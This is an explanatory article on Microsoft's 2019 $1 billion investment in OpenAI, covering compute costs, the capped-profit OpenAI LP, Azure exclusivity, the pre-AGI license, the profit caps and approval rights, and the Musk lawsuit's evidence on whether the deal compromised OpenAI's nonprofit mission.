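# Microsoft's 2019 Investment in OpenAI and Azure Exclusivity

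## Why OpenAI sought a large investor and why Microsoft agreed

On July 22, 2019, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, and become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had begun as a charity less than four years earlier. The money went into OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that the charity had announced in March 2019 and still controlled.

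Much of what outsiders know about why OpenAI and Microsoft made the deal comes from lawsuits, chiefly the one that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk filed against the company in 2024 and later extended to Microsoft. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from that case and cautioned that the exhibits are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his claims. OpenAI has published its own selection in reply.

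### What OpenAI promised in 2015

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) pledged to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The founding papers also ruled out organizing the nonprofit "for the private gain of any person", as Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recounted in a January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

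OpenAI's long-term aim was artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In 2015 it wrote of AI that matches human performance on virtually every intellectual task. By 2019 it used "AGI" to mean a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to expert level. Altman explained the motive in a May 2015 email to Musk, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*. He wrote that if somebody was going to build such a system anyway, it would be better if someone other than Google did it.

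The founders privately hedged on openness almost at once. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to the other three that it would make sense to be less open as the technology came closer. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". So the founders did not take the 2015 announcement as a pledge to publish everything forever, though the public had only the announcement to go by.

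The announcement also listed $1 billion in commitments from backers including Musk, Altman, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Musk had pressed for that number because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending, and he offered to cover any shortfall. He ultimately gave about $38 million.

### Why the computing bill grew

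Cloud computing means renting processors in someone else's data centers instead of buying them. The important processor for AI is the GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. OpenAI builds neural networks, programs that contain many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, a computer repeatedly runs examples through it, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. A bigger network needs more arithmetic for each example and usually more examples, so the cost of training grows faster than the size of the network.

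In a June 2017 email to Musk that OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever explained why this had become urgent. A large cluster had once let a laboratory run more experiments but had not made any single experiment faster, so a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of GPUs, and Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. A later OpenAI analysis, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, an increase of more than 300,000 times.

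In July 2017, Sutskever asked to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He estimated that this would cost no more than $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million for operation over the next year, roughly what Musk alone was giving at $5 million a quarter. But Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, and estimated that the hardware needed to reach AGI would cost at most $10 billion.

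### Amazon, Azure, Google

Amazon supplied OpenAI's computing before Microsoft did. Within hours of OpenAI's launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, noticed Amazon Web Services (AWS) among the donors and wrote to his team, "Did we get called to participate?" By August 2016, Microsoft staff had worked out that AWS was selling OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million, under a contract due for renewal in September. They wanted OpenAI as a showcase for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and hoped the association would have a "halo effect" on Azure's new GPU machines.

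Accounts of the Azure deal that followed differ by tens of millions of dollars. Altman told Musk in late August that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" over three years. Under the term sheet he forwarded on September 16, OpenAI would pay $10 million for computing worth $60 million at list prices and would "evangelize" Azure. Musk replied that it made him feel nauseous, and Altman answered that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the "evangelize" term. Four days later Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, reported that Microsoft would do the deal "for a full $50m" with no strings.

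In 2017 the Microsoft executive Brett Tanzer described the deal to colleagues as $10 million for $60 million of Azure services, in a thread that PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes. The $50 million difference is what Altman had called a donation, and a 2024 GeekWire article almost certainly misread Teller as saying that OpenAI would pay that amount. The hourly rates in the same thread, $1.15 per GPU at list price and $0.24 for OpenAI, imply a slightly smaller discount, with $10 million buying about $48 million of computing. Tanzer expected Microsoft to lose $15 million over three years, and OpenAI was on course to use up the whole allowance in half that time.

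The companies announced their partnership in November 2016. *OpenAI and Microsoft* (Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, 2016) described Azure as OpenAI's "primary" cloud platform and said OpenAI expected to use thousands to tens of thousands of Azure machines. OpenAI remained free to buy computing from other providers, and soon did.

OpenAI moved away from Microsoft over the cost of computing for Dota 2, a computer game played by two teams of five. In June 2017, Musk called Nadella to ask for 10,000 GPU servers. On August 11, an OpenAI program beat top human players at a simpler one-against-one version of the game. Later that month, Altman asked Microsoft for help with the full game, which he priced at "something like $300M at Azure list prices". OpenAI could fund only some of that. Jason Zander, one of Microsoft's cloud executives, liked the publicity, but he called the deal a non-starter after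 his team found that it would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract. Altman then proposed a partnership with Microsoft's Xbox games division, with an open offer to share OpenAI's technology. Xbox was interested, but not enough to cover the extra $35–50 million in Azure credits.

OpenAI took the project to Google, and by June 2018 its Dota 2 bots were training on 128,000 processor cores and 256 GPUs in Google's cloud, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). In December 2018, three months before OpenAI publicly announced OpenAI LP, Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

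### From donations to OpenAI LP

While Microsoft was pricing the Dota request, OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would pay for its later work. According to Brockman's notes of a July 2017 meeting, Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. They then fell out over control. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the equity and to be chief executive, and in September he had a new corporation registered for the purpose. Brockman and Sutskever objected, writing that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk broke off the talks the same day and refused to fund OpenAI further unless the others committed to staying with the nonprofit. According to the judge's summary, which is less flattering to OpenAI, Musk insisted throughout those discussions that it remain a "philanthropic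 endeavor", and he suggested attaching it to his car company, Tesla, as a source of cash.

OpenAI's founders disagreed about how much they could raise in donations. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, reported that Brockman and Sutskever thought hundreds of millions of dollars possible with a determined effort. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Both figures fall far short of $10 billion, so the case against relying on donations is strong if AGI needed hardware on that scale and OpenAI had to get there before Google. The case is much weaker if the claim is that OpenAI could not have survived on donations, because Altman wrote in December 2018 that it had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth.

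Musk left before the founders had settled on an alternative. On January 31, 2018, he told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He resigned from the board on February 20 but kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020. Brockman had reported in January that the people he and Sutskever were approaching had some appetite to donate and a "very large appetite" to invest. In December 2018, Musk wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

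On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced a hybrid structure that combined its nonprofit with a new limited partnership, OpenAI LP. It expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much and still put its mission first (OpenAI, 2019). In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners share the profits without running it. The nonprofit became the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners. All the limited partners signed agreements accepting that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's charter came before their returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might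 conflict, such as payouts.

The other safeguard was the profit cap, which limited first-round investors to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could get back up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected later investors to accept lower multiples. Fortune (2019) reported that the first round included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation but not Microsoft, and that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap.

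These caps were very generous. An OpenAI witness later testified that the partnership's cap was "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit would share in the residual profits only after the partnership had met that cap, so the cap would benefit the charity only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable ventures in history. Its founders more or less expected AGI to make it that profitable.

After creating the partnership, OpenAI also moved all its employees into it, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed, according to the ruling on FindLaw. An investor in OpenAI LP would therefore have a stake in practically the whole laboratory. In its March announcement, OpenAI had written only that the partnership employed "most of our staff", which may describe an earlier stage of the same move, and had not mentioned the intellectual property.

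### Microsoft's change of mind

In January 2018, eighteen months before the deal, Microsoft's leaders were still debating Altman's request for more discounted computing and saw little in OpenAI worth paying for. Nadella acknowledged that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any Microsoft team, but complained that Microsoft was just renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing from it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and wrote that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and had also seen no sign of a breakthrough.

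Microsoft's executives hesitated to let OpenAI go because it might move to Amazon. Scott worried that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure on the way out. Another executive feared that OpenAI would then produce some big innovation and share it with Microsoft's competition. PC Gamer credits that remark to Zander, while Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* credits it to the chief scientist, Eric Horvitz. Something other than this fear must have led Microsoft to invest in 2019, because its executives already had the fear in January 2018 and let OpenAI go anyway.

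Microsoft agreed partly because OpenAI could now offer it a share of the laboratory, where before it had only asked for a discount. Scott, who in March 2018 had wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans, had dinner with Altman later that year. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Scott testified in 2026 that he learned at the dinner of a $500 million funding round and of the capped-profit structure, which he found "surprising and interesting". He also learned that Hoffman, a donor to OpenAI and a member of Microsoft's board, was investing.

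Microsoft agreed mainly because of competition from Google. On June 12, 2019, Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had been wrong to dismiss the leading AI laboratories while they competed at games (Nadella and Scott 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). They had since used the same infrastructure to work on language. Microsoft had tried to replicate BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Even with Google's design, training took about six months because Microsoft's infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft began, which gave it a year to put the model into products and move on to larger models. Scott could see the results in Google's search engine and in Gmail. He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

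This email deserves more weight than most of the record because it surfaced in the antitrust case against Google and Musk's lawyers did not choose it, though much of its four pages is redacted. Confino (2024) wrote in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* that the exchange would "ultimately kick-start" Microsoft's AI investment, but this overstates its role. Altman had been working on a Microsoft deal since December, and Nadella had evidently already made up his mind, since he forwarded Scott's message to the finance chief, Amy Hood, as a very good explanation of "why I want us to do this".

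The same month, Scott and Hood sent Microsoft's board a confidential memo asking it to approve the $1 billion. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead with its own training infrastructure and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. He also argued that Azure lacked a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer with jobs so large that Microsoft would learn from them what it needed to build. Google had such a customer in its own researchers. OpenAI's demand for computing had been the reason to refuse it in 2018, but was now a good part of its value. Hood wrote in July that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it Azure than from any capped return on the investment.

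The memo was a request for money, which created an incentive to make the gap look wide. Still, Scott had told Nadella and Gates much the same thing in private.

Gates was not persuaded. Nadella testified that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that he preferred to develop the technology inside Microsoft. In an interview quoted in Business Chief's *Why Bill Gates Warned Microsoft’s CEO Over OpenAI Investment*, Nadella also recalled Gates predicting that Microsoft would "burn this billion dollars". Both remarks come from Nadella's memory years later. In an appendix to the board memo, Scott argued that Microsoft's "gaps in experience and talent" would make an in-house program slow and risky. He and Nadella also thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the other approaches of the time.

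Gates may have objected because he worried about dependence, and that concern was harder to answer. In 2026 testimony reported by GeekWire, Nadella acknowledged that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so its own AI teams would have to make do with less computing power. He called the decision a "one-way door", and the board approved it.

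## What the 2019 agreement gave each side

Altman negotiated the investment contract over 30 days, and the companies signed it early in July 2019, according to *With $1 billion from Microsoft*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Sunday Guardian. Microsoft (2019) announced on July 22 that the companies would jointly build new supercomputing technology for Azure, that OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and that Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing new AI technologies. OpenAI (2019) added that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider and that OpenAI intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

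The companies left Microsoft's profit cap and its power to block changes at OpenAI LP out of both announcements. Those terms were in two private contracts: an investment agreement, and a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement (JDCA) that covered the supercomputer, the cloud and licensing. Outsiders know about both contracts mainly from the January 2026 ruling on FindLaw and from exhibits in the same case.

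### The billion dollars

In exchange for $1 billion, Microsoft received a convertible limited partnership interest in OpenAI LP, with rights to as much as $20 billion of its profits. "Convertible" means the holder can exchange the interest for another form of ownership on agreed conditions. GeekWire also found an option for a second $1 billion investment in the exhibits. Microsoft seems either to have let the option lapse or to have made it part of the 2021 round, because the initial $1 billion, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 add up to the $13 billion total in its board papers.

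Some observers suspected in 2019 that Microsoft was paying in Azure credits. Brockman replied on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that it was a "cash investment", according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft teams up with OpenAI in new $1B artificial intelligence partnership* (2019). The court's account is consistent with this, as it describes a $1 billion investment and doesn't mention credits.

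But OpenAI had also agreed to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft, so the cash was much more like credits than Brockman's answer suggests. Altman told the New York Times that most of the money would go toward computing power. The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain* (2019), a Financial Times reprint, concluded that "much of the money" would go back to Microsoft. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, wrote more cautiously that some of it might. Nobody gave a percentage. If Altman was right, more than $500 million would go toward computing, and Microsoft would receive that amount minus whatever OpenAI paid other providers before it finished moving to Azure.

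If OpenAI spent, say, $700 million of the investment on Azure, Microsoft would record that amount as revenue but would have to pay for the machines and electricity. It would keep only its margin on the computing, plus an interest in OpenAI that might pay $20 billion. OpenAI could spend cash on things that Azure credits would not buy, notably researchers' salaries. It had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to tax disclosures that Kahn cites.

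### Azure exclusivity

In the JDCA, Microsoft agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and to be the only cloud supplier to both OpenAI LP and the nonprofit. OpenAI told Fortune in July 2019 that the money was going to OpenAI LP but that the partnership was with the whole entity. If the clause had bound only OpenAI LP, the nonprofit could have bought computing from Google or Amazon for its own research, but it would have had little need to, because its employees and nearly all its intellectual property had moved to OpenAI LP.

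Reports at the time differed on how strict the exclusivity was. OpenAI wrote "exclusive cloud provider" without qualification, and Microsoft put "exclusive computing partnership" in its headline, but Kahn described Azure only as OpenAI's preferred platform. According to SiliconANGLE, the contract called for Microsoft to "eventually" become the only source of computing power. OpenAI probably had time to move, since it had been using Google's cloud the year before and could not have shifted all its work at once.

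The restriction applied only to OpenAI. Microsoft could sell the improved Azure to anyone, and it promised in its announcement that other developers would benefit. OpenAI could also still take money from other investors, as SiliconANGLE pointed out. But OpenAI gave up the threat of switching cloud providers, which had served it well. It had dropped Amazon for Microsoft in 2016 and had taken its Dota 2 project to Google when Microsoft would not pay. In return, Microsoft promised a computing platform "of unprecedented scale".

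### The license

Microsoft was also making itself dependent on OpenAI. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", and that he therefore wanted to be sure of access to the intellectual property the partnership produced (GeekWire).

In the July announcement, OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would mean changing its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead. Two days later, Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He said that if licensing something would be contrary to the mission, "we won't do it".

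The JDCA also granted Microsoft an exclusive license to commercialize one of OpenAI's models for one year. During that year, OpenAI could not release the model as open source for anyone to use and modify.

These two accounts are compatible only if OpenAI could choose which model to license. It would then have had to license a model, but would have had no obligation to license "any given technology". If the contract named the model, or let Microsoft choose it, then Brockman's statement was wrong about that model. The court's summary of the JDCA doesn't specify how the model was to be chosen.

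Even on the kinder reading, Brockman left out what a donor from 2015 would most have wanted to know. He called Microsoft a preferred partner, which implies there could be others, when it was an exclusive licensee. He also did not mention that OpenAI had given up, even temporarily, the right to open-source a model. In OpenAI's defense, the restriction was narrow, and its founders had privately agreed in 2016 that they need not share all their science. I think Brockman's account was incomplete, but calling it false would require evidence about who chose the model.

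### Why the license stopped at AGI

Microsoft could license only what OpenAI built before AGI. OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefited all of humanity, and an AGI license would have given one company a privileged claim on it. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI would license some of its earlier technologies to fund the work on AGI.

OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Under the terms that GeekWire describes, Microsoft would then have lost access to future models. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* calls the board's power "sole authority", so Microsoft had no formal say. OpenAI's conflict rule for directors with a financial stake would presumably have applied, because the decision could have cost investors a lot of money.

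It was much less clear what the board would be looking for. In 2019 OpenAI was using two descriptions of AGI that did not match. Its charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The July announcement instead described a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to expert level. A program that could answer expert questions in every field but could not work unsupervised would fit the second description but not the first. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, objects that a contract that depends on AGI needs something more concrete than the charter's wording. The companies later agreed on a test based on profits, and eventually dropped the exclusion.

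Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information. Harry Shum had similarly told his Microsoft colleagues by early 2018 that he had seen no immediate AGI breakthrough on his visit to OpenAI. In the contract, however, the two companies discussed AGI as matter-of-factly as they might a cloud service or a robotic arm, according to The Irish Times' *How $1bn from Microsoft could help to mimic the brain*. The clause was easy to agree on because OpenAI believed that it was keeping the most important technology in human history, while Microsoft believed that it was giving up almost nothing.

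### What the profit cap limited

Microsoft invested much more than the first-round investors, but its returns were capped at 20 times its investment, compared with 100 times for theirs.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, still doubted that the cap limited much. In an email to Nadella, Scott and others on July 14, 2019, she wrote that it was "larger than 90% of public companies". She was not sure that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", but said that was "Sam's call". OpenAI answered this kind of criticism the same month, telling Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity.

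Whether Hood or OpenAI was right depends on how much money OpenAI LP eventually made. Suppose that the partnership's total cap, which an OpenAI witness put at more than $250 billion, was exactly $250 billion and that the nonprofit would receive everything above it:

- If OpenAI LP paid out $100 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would get nothing.
- If it paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would get $50 billion, or a sixth.
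- If it paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get half.
- If it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get three quarters.

So "most of the value" would reach the nonprofit only if OpenAI LP paid out more than half a trillion dollars. Hood's remark holds for any outcome an investor would normally plan for, while OpenAI's reply holds if it built AGI and AGI was as profitable as its founders expected. A charity that expected to build AGI could reasonably accept these terms, but it took a real risk of receiving nothing even if the company became very successful.

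Microsoft's 2019 cap also explains a larger number that came out at the trial in May 2026. Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had given the board a figure of $92 billion for the return on its investments in OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) presented this as a target, and GeekWire as a projection. The ruling on FindLaw contains the figures from which to rebuild it:

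| Investment | Amount | Most Microsoft could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

The $92 billion is the sum of three caps, and was the most Microsoft could receive under the initial terms. It gives little indication of what Microsoft expected to receive. Nadella confirmed the figures but testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. The 2019 investment had the best terms of the three for Microsoft, since it made up a thirteenth of the money but more than a fifth of the maximum return.

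The caps were also set to rise, because the $60 billion was to grow by 20 percent a year from January 2025. At that rate it would have doubled in about four years, raising the total to roughly $156 billion.

### Approval rights and the board seat

Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in OpenAI LP. Microsoft still had a great deal of power over certain decisions, according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire found among the exhibits. OpenAI LP needed its limited partners' approval for "Major Decisions," which included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution.

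A merger needed approval from limited partners who had together contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of the total, so Microsoft could effectively block a merger or supply the limited partners' approval by itself, even if all the others disagreed.

New investors could not easily have diluted this power. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of the capital, the total was about $1.18 billion, and everyone else had contributed about $176 million. Other investors would have needed to add more than $824 million, with Microsoft adding nothing, to outvote it.

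Brockman's description may still have been accurate, because a partner's share of the company could differ from its share of the contributed capital. OpenAI's employees were also limited partners, and they could have a claim on its profits without investing any money. The caps suggest that these claims were large. If the other investors had contributed $176 million and could all receive 100 times that, their caps would total $17.6 billion. Together with Microsoft's $20 billion, that is less than $38 billion of a total cap of more than $250 billion. Most of the rest presumably belonged to employees, unless the OpenAI witness who gave the total was also counting later investments. Measured by its cap, Microsoft held about 8 percent of OpenAI LP. Readers of Brockman's phrase in 2019 could tell roughly how much Microsoft owned, but not that OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to restructure.

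Microsoft's veto over Major Decisions also gave it much less than control, since it could block a merger but not initiate one. The reported list of decisions did not give it the power to choose OpenAI's chief executive, direct the research or decide when to release a model. The nonprofit kept those powers as general partner. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on acquisitions and investments, later testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. He also confirmed that its approval rights covered OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation. Those rights gave Microsoft a strong bargaining position in the 2025 negotiations.

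Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet exercised the right, and it still had no seat when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The seat would probably have added less to Microsoft's power than the veto did. The other directors could have outvoted Microsoft's representative, and OpenAI's conflict rule would have limited that representative on the questions that mattered most to Microsoft. The main benefit would have been information, such as earlier warning of Altman's dismissal, which Microsoft's leaders learned of only minutes before he did.

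In both contracts, the nonprofit and OpenAI LP also each assured Microsoft that they had the legal authority to sign and that the agreements would not put them in breach of any obligation to a third party. Investors routinely ask for such assurances, so the clause is weak evidence of what Microsoft knew or feared about OpenAI's obligations to its donors, even though Scott had wondered in March 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans.

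## Whether the deal compromised OpenAI's nonprofit mission

Criticism began within two days of the deal's announcement, when Kahn quoted Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project". Recht thought that anyone who believed Musk and Altman were "forming something for the good of mankind" had been fooling themselves. He was attacking the nonprofit more than the deal, and he could not have known most of the terms.

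If Recht was right, OpenAI never had a sincere mission for Microsoft to compromise. Musk held that OpenAI had a real mission and betrayed it. In September 2020, after news that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's language model GPT-3, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". His charge is easier to test than Recht's because he sued four years later, and the lawsuit produced relevant documents and testimony.

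### The case against the deal

Musk is an awkward advocate for this argument, though it does not depend on him. In 2023 he launched xAI, a for-profit competitor of OpenAI, and according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), he testified that he had supported a for-profit arm but not one that overshadowed the nonprofit.

In 2015 OpenAI's founders agreed that its technology "would be owned by the foundation", according to the ruling on FindLaw. By the time critics objected to the deal, OpenAI LP had the technology and the staff, and Microsoft had a veto, an exclusive license and the cloud business. Each of these arrangements might be defensible alone, but together they left the charity with little of its own except the legal right to give orders.

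Nadella's testimony supports this. GeekWire reported that he testified under cross-examination that he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. The nonprofit did produce research and open-source technology before 2019, when it employed OpenAI's researchers and they released tools for training and comparing AI systems. But his testimony is damaging for the years after the transfer, because a board with no staff has to learn about the company it oversees from that company's managers, and Altman was chief executive of both the nonprofit and the company.

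### The defense

OpenAI's defense is that the mission needed more computing than donors would fund. Altman testified that Musk had "abandoned us" and "jeopardized the mission", as quoted in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer told the jurors that the defendants could not win unless the jury believed Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jurors did not have to rely on Altman's word about the need for money, because Musk had written in December 2018 that OpenAI needed billions per year.

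Nadella testified that Microsoft took an enormous risk on a laboratory no one else was willing to fund. The claim about funding is overstated, since other investors had put in roughly $176 million, but no rival offer of $1 billion is publicly known.

Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". A critic could reply that control by one company is no better. OpenAI's best answer is that the contract excluded AGI from Microsoft's license.

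Nadella told the court that the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), defense lawyers put the nonprofit's stake in the company at roughly $200 billion, when the whole company was worth about $852 billion. That is far more than a fundraising campaign could plausibly have raised.

The 2019 deal deserves only part of the credit, because the size of the nonprofit's stake depends on a 2025 restructuring that also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. If OpenAI had kept the 2019 terms and eventually paid out $852 billion, with caps still totaling $250 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $600 billion. This comparison is crude because it treats a valuation as a payout, later investors' caps would have reduced the nonprofit's share, and some of those investors might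 have refused capped returns. Still, it suggests that the 2019 terms were better for the nonprofit than the ones that replaced them, at least if OpenAI succeeds.

A charity can also become rich without doing the work its donors funded. The founders set up the nonprofit to develop AI for the public, and an endowment is only a means to that end. The defense would be much stronger if the nonprofit had spent the years after 2019 making grants or publishing research.

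### Openness

OpenAI's founders gave themselves wide discretion over openness. The founding papers said only that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". Keeping one model closed for a year is a small departure from that promise.

The reason for the delay matters more than its length. Sutskever argued in 2016 that OpenAI should share less once AGI was close. OpenAI could withhold a model for that reason and still claim to be serving the public. But under the license, it kept a model closed so that Microsoft could sell it. The critics are right that this is the kind of financial pressure OpenAI had promised to be free of.

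OpenAI departed much further from the founders' agreement about ownership when it moved the nonprofit's intellectual property into OpenAI LP. In her account on FindLaw, Judge Gonzalez Rogers presents the transfer as OpenAI's own step and does not list it among the terms of Microsoft's contracts. But Microsoft would hardly have paid $1 billion for a share in a partnership with no staff or technology, so OpenAI presumably made the transfer partly to attract outside money.

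### Control

Microsoft had no voting rights at OpenAI, but Musk's lawyers argued that its approval rights amounted to control. Wetter acknowledged under cross-examination by one of them that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98 percent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit entity, and so held effective approval rights over major transactions, GeekWire reported.

The 98 percent figure almost certainly describes 2023 or later. Microsoft had invested $3 billion by the end of 2021. If that were 98 percent of the total, other investors would have contributed about $61 million, which is less than they had already contributed by 2019. If Microsoft's later total of $13 billion is 98 percent, the others contributed about $265 million, which is consistent with the 2019 amount. The date doesn't affect the veto, because Microsoft's 85 percent share in 2019 was already enough for it.

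Wetter also testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that needs someone's permission will usually find out what they would accept before it asks. A veto can therefore shape decisions even if its holder never uses it. Microsoft's record would look the same whether it never interfered or OpenAI never proposed anything that Microsoft disliked.

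In February 2022, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", meaning the risk of breaking the rule that a charity must not serve private interests. The nonprofit must still have had control, because otherwise OpenAI would not have needed to take it away. But within three years of the deal, Altman was treating that control as a legal problem and discussing how to solve it with OpenAI's largest investor.

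In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Altman, giving Microsoft only minutes' notice. A board controlled by Microsoft would not have done that. Altman was reinstated within days, and Musk's lawyers pointed to Microsoft's role in his return.

While Altman was out, he and other OpenAI insiders asked Nadella about possible new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a video game executive who had been on Amazon's board, because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. He testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

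Legally, it probably could have. But a charity choosing people to protect its mission has little reason to care whether they have ties to its investor's competitors. This is the best evidence that Microsoft's influence reached the nonprofit itself. However, it dates from after Microsoft had committed $13 billion, so it is much weaker evidence of how much influence Microsoft gained from its $1 billion investment in 2019.

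### What Microsoft knew

In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI was planning a commercial venture. Scott wondered in a March 7 email to colleagues whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about the plans. He wrote that, ideologically, he could not imagine they had funded an open effort to concentrate talent "so that they could then go build a closed, for profit thing". Musk's lawyers cited the email as evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission before it invested.

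Scott gave a narrower account at trial. He testified that he had been asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue its plans, and that he worried the talks would be "a big distraction". The donor he had in mind, he said, was his friend Hoffman, not Musk. Learning later that year that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI LP would have settled that question.

The part about Hoffman is believable, but the explanation does not fit the rest of the email. Scott wrote about donors in the plural, and "ideologically" and "closed" refer to OpenAI's purpose, not its legal standing. He also testified that he did not know at the time whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier email in which Horvitz told Scott that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet".

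However, Scott was writing about an earlier plan, not the structure that Microsoft later funded. In March 2018, Altman planned to sell "vertically integrated AI training hardware and related services", and Scott testified that he first heard of the capped-profit structure months later. The email strongly suggests that Scott understood what donors expected, but it is poor evidence of what he thought about the 2019 deal.

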